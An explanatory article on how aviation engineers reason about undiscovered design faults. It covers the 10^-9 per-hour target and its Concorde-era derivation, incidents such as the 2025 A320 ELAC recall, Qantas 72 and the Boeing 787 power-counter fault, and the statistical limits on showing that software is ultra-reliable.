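# Undiscovered faults in aircraft and other complex systems, and how engineers reason about the risk that remains

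## Faults, failures and the target of one in a billion

An undiscovered fault is a defect in a machine, its design or its software that nobody has found yet. Airliners have such faults, and so do power stations, railway signalling systems and other machines too complex to test in every possible state. Engineers can limit the harm a defect does even before finding it, and they can try to estimate the risk that remains. Civil aviation has attached numbers to this problem since the 1960s.

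Before a new type of airliner may carry passengers, its manufacturer must show a regulator that the design meets published safety rules. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both agencies use the number 25.1309 for their central rule on an aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls, electrics and hydraulics. Under this rule, the manufacturer works out what could go wrong, how bad each outcome would be and how often to expect it.

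### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a requirement, design, program or part that can cause a failure under the right conditions. A failure is the event in which a part or system stops doing what it should. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way of complying with the rule. It makes the same distinction but uses the word "error" for a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves.

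One example is the thrust reverser, which redirects a jet engine's exhaust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. If it opened in flight, the aircraft could become uncontrollable, so locks hold it shut. When the FAA revised the rule, one commenter objected that reversers had deployed in flight three times in a year. The agency replied in the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), that no reverser had deployed in any of those cases. Each was either a false warning or a primary lock failure in which the reverser door moved slightly before the secondary lock stopped it.

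A lock breaking through wear or corrosion is a random hardware failure. It happens on one aircraft at an unpredictable moment, while identical locks on other aircraft still hold. If the locks are sound but a programmer wrote the reverser's control logic to treat an altimeter reading of zero as proof that the aircraft is on the ground, that is a design fault. Every aircraft of the type has it from delivery, without anything wearing out. The fault does no harm until an altimeter wrongly reads zero at cruising height.

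A latent failure is one that has already happened without alerting anyone. Suppose the secondary lock breaks while the primary lock still holds. The door stays shut, no light comes on in the cockpit, and the aircraft flies with one lock instead of the intended two. Engineers could list this possibility before the first flight and schedule a check for it, and the rules now limit how long such a failure may stay hidden. They can't list the fault in the altimeter logic until somebody notices it.

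### The constant failure rate

For random hardware failures engineers usually start from a failure rate, written λ (lambda), which is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. The simplest model takes λ as constant: in every short interval the part has the same small chance of failing, however old it is. Surviving t hours means surviving all the short intervals one after another, and multiplying those chances together gives

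probability of surviving t hours = e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718.

A lock that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has a failure rate, λ, of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Its chance of surviving a ten-hour flight is e^(−0.0001), or about 0.9999, and its chance of surviving a year of 3,000 flying hours is e^(−0.03), or about 0.97. Its chance of reaching 100,000 hours is e^(−1), or about 0.37, so a given lock will probably fail before then, even though 100,000 hours is the average life. When λt is small, the chance of failure within t hours is very nearly λt, so engineers can often just multiply the failure rate by the time.

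If two such locks both work at take-off and fail independently, the chance that both break during the same ten-hour flight is about 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Ordinary parts can therefore give a figure of one in a billion on paper.

However, a constant λ means that a lock that has flown 50,000 hours is exactly as likely to survive its next flight as a new one. That can be a fair approximation for electronic components in mid-life, but a poor one for metal that cracks or bearings that wear, because their failure rate rises with age.

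Design faults fit even less well. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a mechanical engineer can to some degree choose a part's reliability by setting its design and manufacturing parameters. A software designer has very little of that control. Software fails when a particular, non-obvious combination of events occurs, without any identifiable stress first exceeding a limit. A design fault still causes failures at some frequency, but that frequency depends on how often its triggering conditions occur in use, and no catalogue of component data contains it. Littlewood and Strigini argue that replacing the program with circuitry may not help much, because a pure hardware version of an equally complex job may be just as hard to validate.

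They also describe aviation's 10⁻⁹ requirement as excluding software faults. For those, regulators rely on standards for how manufacturers develop and check their software.

### Severity and permitted probability

The rule ties the permitted probability to the harm. Its unit of account is the failure condition, an effect on the aircraft or the people in it that one or more failures or errors cause. "Loss of all hydraulic pressure" would be one, whichever pumps and pipes were to blame. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes:

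| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability, in words | Upper limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: expected at least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew; possibly injuries | Remote: not expected on each aircraft, but may occur several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁵ |
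| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: may occur a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

The manufacturer need not calculate anything for minor failure conditions, but a calculation alone is generally not enough for catastrophic ones, because the data and methods behind it are too uncertain.

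The boundaries between classes involve judgment. Canada's regulator wanted to classify any condition that causes a death as catastrophic. The FAA declined, citing its own past findings, industry practice and the European definition. It also dropped a draft note that defined the "small number" of deaths in a hazardous condition as one, after manufacturers called that too restrictive. In practice, applicants have interpreted "small number" differently depending on the size of the aircraft and of the fleet.

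For the two strictest limits, "on the order of" can include a result within a factor of three, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ may satisfy a limit of 10⁻⁹. To get a probability per flight hour, the analyst normally takes the probability of the condition on a flight of average length and divides by that length in hours. For a condition that can arise only in one phase, such as landing, the FAA has the analyst divide by one hour instead. Otherwise a landing failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight would be counted as 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour on a ten-hour route because of the time spent in cruise.

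### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's history of the subject, Britain's regulator in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft system design. It reasoned that severe accidents from this cause should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of an aircraft's systems together.

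A limit on the total is awkward to use, since nobody can tell whether a design meets it until someone has analysed every system and added up the results. The regulator found that impractical while certifying Concorde. So it assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions caused by its systems, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred conditions was assumed rather than counted. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a section of the European certification specifications that also contains rule 25.1309 and its guidance, gives the same derivation and says that the number was "assumed, arbitrarily". The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition depends directly on that number. An aircraft with a thousand catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a total of 10⁻⁶ per hour, equal to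 the whole severe-accident rate from which the British calculation began. The division also assigns the whole allowance to conditions on the analyst's list, leaving none for those that nobody thought of.

Accounts of the starting point differ slightly. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts systems-related accidents at four per ten million hours and describes 10⁻⁷ as a deliberate improvement on that record. The two regulators describe the target as simply matching the past rate. Both then divide the target by a hundred, and a factor of four hardly matters at this level of precision.

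The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982, in the first edition of its circular, and has kept the numbers since. The current edition states that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are for judging contributors to risk that an analyst can handle statistically, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not suffice if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. The FAA justifies keeping the numbers on the grounds that aircraft designed under them and the accompanying qualitative rules have had an acceptable safety record. That record is evidence for the numbers and rules together, but it cannot show that any particular 10⁻⁹ was correct.

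### What the figure means for a fleet

Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, at a rate of one failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), the probability of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is about 0.1. The constant-rate model gives a similar result. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 90 million hours, so the expected number of failures is 0.09 and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 0.086. They consider the 10⁻⁹ target reasonable because the system is likely to be one of many critical systems on the aircraft.

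That result is for one failure condition. Lloyd and Tye, writing for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in 1982, calculated the combined risk from all hundred. They found that a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would experience one of the catastrophic effects about once in 30-odd years, which they considered close to "virtually never". The mailing-list discussion *Difference between software reliability and astrology* quotes the passage.

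That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the fleet. If each of their hundred conditions occurred at its limit in the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the expected number of catastrophic events over 30 years would be nine. The actual number could be much lower, because real designs can come in well under the limit on many conditions. But the more aircraft of a type are sold, the less closely the numerical limit matches the verbal definition (not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type). That definition has also narrowed. The FAA says its objective was that no such condition would be anticipated on any airliner covered by the standard, but that in practice it can assess only one type at a time.

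### No catastrophe from a single failure

A single failure must not cause a catastrophic failure condition, however low its calculated probability. This rule is older than the numerical targets. The Concorde standard set no numerical probability for an individual catastrophic condition, because no single failure was to be able to cause one. Designers have to assume that any one element, component or connection may fail during any flight. If deployment of a thrust reverser in flight would be catastrophic, a reverser with only one lock would not comply, even if the manufacturer had calculated a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for that lock.

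Such a ban is worth having alongside a number because the number may be wrong. The FAA concedes that data on component failure rates are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates. If safety depends on one part and its real λ is a thousand times the calculated one, nothing else prevents an accident when that part fails. A second, independent lock still holds the door if the first fails far more often than estimated.

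Some manufacturers have resisted this. During the 2024 revision, Bombardier, Airbus and the Canadian regulator asked for a related rule, on how system failures affect the aircraft's structure, to exempt single failures that an applicant shows to be extremely improbable. Boeing opposed the exemption. The FAA refused it because it would reduce safety, and repeated its long-standing position that it cannot accept a single failure as extremely improbable.

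There are narrow exceptions. A manufacturer may set aside a failure mode if any knowledgeable, experienced person would say unequivocally that it will not happen, but may not use a probability calculation to make that case. The FAA may also accept a single failure that leads to catastrophe only in combination with an extremely remote operating or environmental condition. Separate rules cover jammed flight controls and engine rotors that burst through their casings.

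The FAA counts any set of failures as a "single" failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent of one another. For example, two identical computers might run the faulty altimeter logic, each meant to check the other before the reverser unlocks. Given the same false reading, both would indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. This counts as one failure, and adding a third identical computer would not change that.

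## The evidence that certified aircraft contain undiscovered faults

The altimeter fault in the thrust reverser was an invented example, but investigators have documented many real faults. The most widespread recent one became known on 30 October 2025.

### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

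Suspicion fell on one of the aircraft's two elevator-aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC was faulty and that it had replaced the unit, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

Four weeks later Airbus sent operators an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). It described a vulnerability in ELAC B, one version of the computer, when running L104 software "in case of exposure to solar flares". In the worst case the elevator could move without a command, far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions did not have the problem. Airbus told operators to return to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. EASA made this compulsory the same day through an emergency airworthiness directive, an order to correct an unsafe condition, and the FAA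 issued its own.

The order affected about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. The National (2025) counted roughly 11,300 in operation. Most of the affected aircraft needed the older software loaded, and Airbus allowed three hours of labour for the job. Fortune (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025).

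FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as an update designed to protect against in-flight loss of control. In making this safety improvement to a working version, Airbus introduced a vulnerability that passed certification and reached half the fleet.

### Doubts about the radiation explanation

A high-energy particle passing through a microchip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. Airbus blamed "intense solar radiation" in its press statement. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025), radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, called that wording "somewhat puzzling" and pointed out that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal on 30 October. A large solar event occurred on 11 November, nearly two weeks later.

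A particle from outside the solar system could have done the same thing on a day with little solar activity. *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, considers such a cosmic ray the most plausible cause. It says that Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. This argument by elimination depends on the engineers having thought of every possible cause.

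It is also odd that older software would fix a radiation problem, since a program cannot stop particles from hitting a chip. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) suggested two explanations. The L104 hardware might be more sensitive to particles, or the L104 program might contain a new action that corrupted data could trigger. He later added that the new software might have dropped protective code that the earlier version had. Airbus's instructions count against the hardware explanation, because on many aircraft the mechanic changes only the program and keeps the same computer.

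According to a notice from BEA, the French investigation bureau, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and it "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when one of the two computers takes over from the other. The switchover might have caused the movement or resulted from the malfunction. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, the computer's manufacturer. They allege that the airline already knew of a recurring glitch in these computers, but no court has tested that claim.

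Officials have claimed less than Airbus did. The NTSB's account mentions "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". In July 2026 EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still calls the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. In August 2026 the unofficial index NTSB Reports still listed the investigation as ongoing.

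The trigger is therefore uncertain, but the evidence for a design fault is stronger. Particle strikes are normal at 35,000 feet, and a flight-control computer has to tolerate them. Airbus concluded that its computer might not tolerate them with L104, but that the same computer would with L103+. Even if something else triggered the JetBlue event, thousands of aircraft had this vulnerability without anyone knowing.

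### Malaysia Airlines 124

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur when its displays warned the crew that it was close to flying both too fast and too slowly. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

The false data came from the air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), a box that supplies airspeed, attitude and acceleration to other systems. It contained six accelerometers so that it could keep working after some had failed. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), reconstructed what happened:

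1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most accelerometers fail to a reading of zero, but this one gave high values. The unit correctly stopped using it.
2. The airline kept flying the aircraft, as the design allowed, and the unit restarted whenever the electrical system was shut down and switched on again.
3. In August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. A fault in the software then let the unit use accelerometer 5 again, and the false accelerations reached the flight controls about a second before the crew noticed the upset.

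The unit's manufacturer found four other cases in its records in which two accelerometers had failed in one unit. No false output was reported in those cases, because the failed accelerometers had not given similarly high readings. The software fault took effect only after a particular kind of first failure, a restart and then a second failure.

*The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) reports that the fault had been in the unit's original software and that testing had missed it. By the time it was discovered, airlines had been flying the 777 for ten years. Boeing had delivered roughly 500 of them over that period, so at 3,000 hours a year each, the fleet had flown about 8 million hours. The airline had loaded two newer versions of the software into this unit since the first accelerometer failed, and both still contained the fault. The FAA responded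 with an emergency directive requiring operators to replace the software.

### Qantas 72

Three years later, on 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched down twice while cruising at 37,000 feet. The first movement threw almost all the unbelted passengers and crew to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The A330 had three ADIRUs, each measuring the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight-control computers normally averaged the first two values and used the third as a check. If either of the first two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This method filtered out almost every bad reading. But if one unit produced a second false spike 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat the spike as a valid reading and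 push the nose down.

That happened when the first ADIRU began attaching the data for one measurement to the label of another. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) found only one case of this design limitation causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. The ADIRU failure itself had three known occurrences in over 128 million hours of unit operation. Airbus had used reviews, a safety assessment, simulation and testing when it developed the flight-control system in 1991 and 1992, but none of these identified the design limitation.

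Investigators never established what caused the spikes. SIDC says they considered a particle strike extremely unlikely, but the ATSB itself concluded that there was not enough evidence to decide.

Despite the injuries, the fault was within the numerical limit. The ATSB classed the event as hazardous rather than catastrophic, and the limit for hazardous events is 10⁻⁷ per hour. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A rate estimated from a single event is very rough, but this fault could have been in the fleet for its entire life without causing such events more often than permitted.

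### The Boeing 787 and 248 days

The Boeing 787 had a fault that flight hours were unlikely to reveal. The software in its generator control units, which regulate the electricity from the generators, contained a counter that ran while a unit had power. After 248 days of continuous power, the counter would overflow, or exceed the largest number it could store, and the unit would shut its generator down as a precaution.

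If all four main units had been switched on together, they would shut down together. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, whatever it was doing at the time, and the FAA warned that this could lead to loss of control. Its directive of May 2015 did not state the size of the counter, but the period fits one that counts hundredths of a second and has room for 2³¹ of them:

2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.6 days

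Boeing found this fault in laboratory testing, after airlines had operated the 787 for three and a half years and the fleet had flown very roughly a million hours. Those hours were almost irrelevant, because the fault appears only after a single aircraft has been powered continuously for about 6,000 hours. A thousand aircraft could fly for decades without the fault appearing if mechanics switched each one off every few months. As an immediate remedy, the FAA required operators to shut down the power at least every 120 days until Boeing had new software.

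### Looking for faults in certified software

These cases show only faults that somebody triggered or happened to find. Analysts can get a more systematic sample by re-examining software that has already been certified. Britain's Ministry of Defence had this done for the software of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft that also has a civil certificate. The analysts used static analysis, which means examining a program without running it, to find places where the code did not match its specification or contained a defect, such as using a value before it had been set. They called each of these an anomaly.

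Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, reported on such work in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003). Programs in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language designed to make analysis easier, did best but still had about one anomaly in every 250 lines. Programs in C did worst. About one per cent of all anomalies had implications for safety.

Most anomalies were therefore not faults that could endanger an aircraft. Some may not have been program faults, since a mismatch can also mean that the specification is wrong. But the analysts found potentially dangerous errors in software developed to the most demanding level of the civil standard.

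That standard, DO-178B, sets levels of effort according to the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level B is for software whose failure could be hazardous. Peter Amey's *Correctness by Construction* (2002) reported that the C-130J analysis found no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between level A and level B software. The programming language made far more difference. SPARK programs had a tenth as many remaining errors as programs in full Ada, which had a tenth as many as programs in C. Amey worked for the company that developed SPARK, so the ranking of languages should be treated with caution, but the comparison of levels did not promote the company's product.

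The lack of a difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that software at level A, the top level, is normally free of faults. It does not prove that level A's extra work is useless. That work might remove kinds of dangerous error that static analysis does not detect, or the sample might have been too small to show a modest improvement.

Airworthiness directives give a broader but less precise indication. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design, and it typically issues hundreds a year for aircraft, engines and equipment. Many concern wear, cracking, maintenance or manufacturing mistakes, so the total is not a count of design faults. One fault can also lead to several directives. The A320 problem led to an emergency order from EASA, a replacement for that order in July 2026, and the FAA's *Airworthiness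 Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

Physical defects can also spread through part of a fleet unnoticed. Ostrower (2026) reported in *New A321neo quality defect adds pressure to Airbus delivery schedule* that a quality defect affecting roughly 500 A321neos, some in service and others still in production, had emerged in September 2026. Airbus said the defect posed no safety risk, according to KSL's *Airbus identifies A321neo quality defect but says no safety risk*.

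### How certain the claim is

Although past discoveries cannot strictly prove that a particular aircraft has another fault today, a simple calculation shows how unlikely a large design is to have none.

Suppose there are n places where a fault could be, each with a small, independent probability p of containing one. The probability that every place is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). Since np is the expected number of faults, m, this becomes

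probability of no faults = e^(−m)

If the expected number of faults is 1, the probability of having none is about 0.37, so a fault-free design would be plausible. If it is 5, the probability falls to 0.0067, or about one in 150. If it is 50, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻²², which is effectively zero.

German's figures give a rough idea of the size of m. At the best rate he reported, a million lines of code would contain 4,000 anomalies, of which 40 would have safety implications. If the manufacturer then found and corrected nine-tenths of those 40, the expected number remaining, m, would be 4, and the probability that none remained would be e^(−4), or about 0.02. This estimate excludes less serious faults and any faults outside the software.

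The assumption of independence is questionable. One misunderstood requirement can produce faults in several places, and a good team may do well everywhere. Suppose a development process is equally likely to be superb, leaving 0.1 faults on average, or poor, leaving 99.9. The expected number is still 50, but the probability of no faults is about 0.45, because the superb process would usually leave none. So a high average does not by itself rule out a fault-free design. But to believe in one, somebody would have to find it plausible that the manufacturer had been superb at everything, across millions of lines of code and all the hardware. The A320, 777, A330 and 787 came from the two most experienced makers of airliners, and all four had serious faults that certification missed.

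In ordinary usage, then, it is fair to say that a whole airliner "certainly" contains undiscovered faults of some kind. The claim that it contains a fault that could destroy the aircraft is much stronger. The calculation for that claim has to use the expected number of such faults, which is smaller.

By contrast, engineers can check some small components completely. If a lock's logic depends only on three switches, each on or off, there are eight combinations to check. If the expected number of faults left in a component is 0.01, the probability that it has none is 99 per cent. However, an aircraft with a thousand such components would have an expected total of 10 faults, and the probability that every component was fault-free would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Components that are sound individually can also work badly together. Checking the A330's flight-control program with normal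 data would not have revealed what it did with spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

### Why an aircraft with faults can still be very safe

A fault does harm only when its triggering conditions occur and nothing else prevents the consequences. On JetBlue 1230 the autopilot corrected the pitch within seconds. On the Malaysia Airlines flight, the main flight computer compared the false accelerations with those from a separate backup unit. This comparison reduced the first pitching movement, and the captain could still fly by hand.

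To estimate the risk, engineers therefore need to know how often each fault causes an accident as well as how many faults there are. If an aircraft type had 50 faults, each of which would destroy an aircraft once in ten billion flight hours on average, together they would cause 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft considered earlier, flying 90 million hours over 30 years, would expect 0.45 accidents from these faults and would more likely than not have none. A type with only one fault can be far more dangerous if the conditions that trigger the fault are common. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a single flight-control function contributed to two fatal crashes within five months.

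## Why finding and fixing faults leaves the rare ones

Engineers usually find and correct a fault early if the conditions that trigger it are common. Suppose a new program contains one fault that causes a failure every 100 hours of running on average, and another that causes one every 100,000 hours. A fault that causes failures at rate λ stays hidden for t hours with probability e^(−λt), the same formula as for a part surviving t hours. After 1,000 hours of testing, the probability that the first fault is still undiscovered is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, while for the second it is e^(−0.01), or about 99 per cent.

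Long testing therefore removes nearly all the frequent faults but few of the rare ones. There may be enough rare faults to matter together, even though each seldom causes a failure.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

The best-known evidence comes from IBM, where Edward Adams published an analysis in 1984 of how often individual software faults caused problems for customers. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults appeared only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such low rates can be measured because many customers run the same software and their hours add up. IBM had records of those hours because it charged by machine usage. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the data set tiny but notes that most fault data include no measure of usage. Without one, a fault that users reported once might be rare,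 or it might be in a program that hardly anyone runs.

Five thousand years is about 44 million hours, so such a fault has a rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which together fly 3 million hours a year, it would appear about once in 15 years. If the failure were catastrophic, the rate from this one fault would be more than 20 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

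Hunting for these rare faults brings little benefit in ordinary commercial software. One fault that appears monthly causes 12 failures a year, while a thousand faults that each appear once in 5,000 years together cause one failure every five years. Adams concluded that installing fixes in advance helped mostly by removing a small number of frequent faults, found early in the software's life.

The number of faults testers have found is a poor guide to how many remain. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in operation. This may be because testers had worked hardest on those modules, but the study had no data on testing effort. A long list of corrected faults can mean that the program started with many faults,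 that testing was thorough, or both.

### Diminishing returns

A reliability growth model is meant to improve on a simple count. It uses the running times between successive failures, as engineers correct each fault in turn, to estimate the program's current reliability and how that will improve. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command-and-control system under test. The table shows some of their results, with all times in the same units.

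| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 71 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. If the ratio in the last column stopped rising at 70, reaching a mean time of a billion hours would take 70 billion hours of testing. This is one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw the same pattern in their other work. Their explanation is that each correction tends to remove a rarer fault than the one before, so the fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

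Choosing a reliability model is also difficult. Littlewood and Strigini warn that no single model is accurate in all circumstances, and recommend running several on a product's own failure data to see which predicts best. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) counts 18 models in a 1987 textbook. There is still too little data to be confident that any of them is consistently better than the rest, and in Shape of Code's view the evidence has not progressed beyond a 1982 report.

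### Extrapolating to one in a billion

In that report, Nagel and Skrivan (1982), of Boeing, ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to estimate the failure rate of each fault separately. The rates varied widely, which contradicted many popular models, such as the Jelinski–Moranda model, in which every correction improves the program by the same amount. When they plotted the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of faults corrected, the points lay close to a straight line, so each correction cut the rate by a roughly constant proportion. *An experiment in software reliability* reports that NASA's Langley Research Center later found a similar pattern in radar-tracking programs.

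Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, extended these lines to the reliability that aircraft need. In one program, A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first fault to 0.00077 at the sixth. The line they fitted falls by about three-quarters with each fault. Their calculation then goes as follows:

1. The target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them in that time, so the permitted probability per input is 10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.
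2. The 24th fault is the first on the line to fall below that value, so engineers must remove 23.
3. The 23rd has a probability of about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On average it takes 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs to appear, which at ten a second is about 340,000 years.

Their target is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the same line, meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit would require removing 22 faults, the last of which would take about 80,000 years to appear.

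Extrapolating a line from six points across twelve powers of ten is risky, and the points don't fit it especially well. A line through only the last four is much flatter, and would require engineers to remove nearly 70 faults, the last of which would take roughly a million years to appear. But the conclusion hardly depends on the line, because the last fault that must be removed usually causes failures only somewhat more often than the target rate. Waiting for it to appear therefore takes almost as long as waiting for a failure at the target rate. Across the six programs in the experiment, the number of faults to remove ranged from 9 to 58, but the last one would always take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

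Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing. If a slow system receives one input a minute and tests run a thousand times faster than real use, the last fault would take between 19 and 66 years to appear. But flight-control computers take about ten or more inputs a second. Testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

### A worst-case bound

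In their 1996 paper, *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield calculated how bad the remaining faults could be on average, without using the observed failures. They started from N faults with unknown failure rates.

After a million hours of running, a fault with a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would almost certainly have appeared and been fixed. A fault with a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would almost certainly still be there, but would add only 10⁻⁸ per hour to the program's failure rate. A fault with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would add more than either, 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on average, because it has a 37 per cent chance of having survived and is still fairly frequent.

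In general, a fault's expected contribution after t hours is its rate multiplied by its chance of having survived:

expected contribution = λe^(−λt)

The derivative of this expression with respect to λ is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. The worst possible rate is therefore 1/t, and a fault with that rate contributes (1/t) × e^(−1), or 1/(et). No fault can contribute more on average, whatever its rate, so for N faults

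expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(et)

With 100 faults and a million hours, the bound is 100 ÷ (2.718 × 10⁶), or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. To bring it down to 10⁻⁹ would take

t = 100 ÷ (2.718 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁰ hours

The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need about 12,000 years to fly that long, and about 120 years even for a single fault.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, stress that the bound applies to an average. A single fault with the worst possible rate has either been removed, leaving a failure rate of zero, or remains, with its full rate of 1/t, which is 2.7 times the bound. With many faults, these differences largely even out. N, the number of faults, has to be estimated separately, for example from the size of the program and the number of faults in similar ones. If the estimate is half the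 true value, the bound will be half what it should be.

The bound is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every fault had the most harmful rate. Real faults probably have rates spread over many powers of ten. An input must pass a series of branches to reach code deep inside a program, and the probabilities of taking each branch multiply to give widely differing results. Such products tend towards a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, tested this idea on 28 known faults in a European Space Agency program of over 10,000 lines, and found that the distribution of failure rates was close to the predicted one. Earlier work had found that a log-normal distribution also fitted Adams's IBM data.

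If σ is the spread of the natural logarithms of the rates, the bound becomes N/(√(2π)σt). For some IBM and Stratus operating systems, σ is between about 2.6 and 3.5. If σ is 3, the bound for 100 faults and a million hours falls from 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is still thousands of times too high for a catastrophic failure condition.

### Counting the faults seen once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on another approach at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. It estimates what a sample has missed without needing to know N. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests on randomly chosen inputs, repairing nothing in between, and record which fault each failure came from. Fault A causes 40 failures, fault B causes 12, and faults C, D and E cause one each. The Good–Turing estimate is

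chance that the next test reveals a new fault ≈ faults seen exactly once ÷ number of tests = 3/10,000

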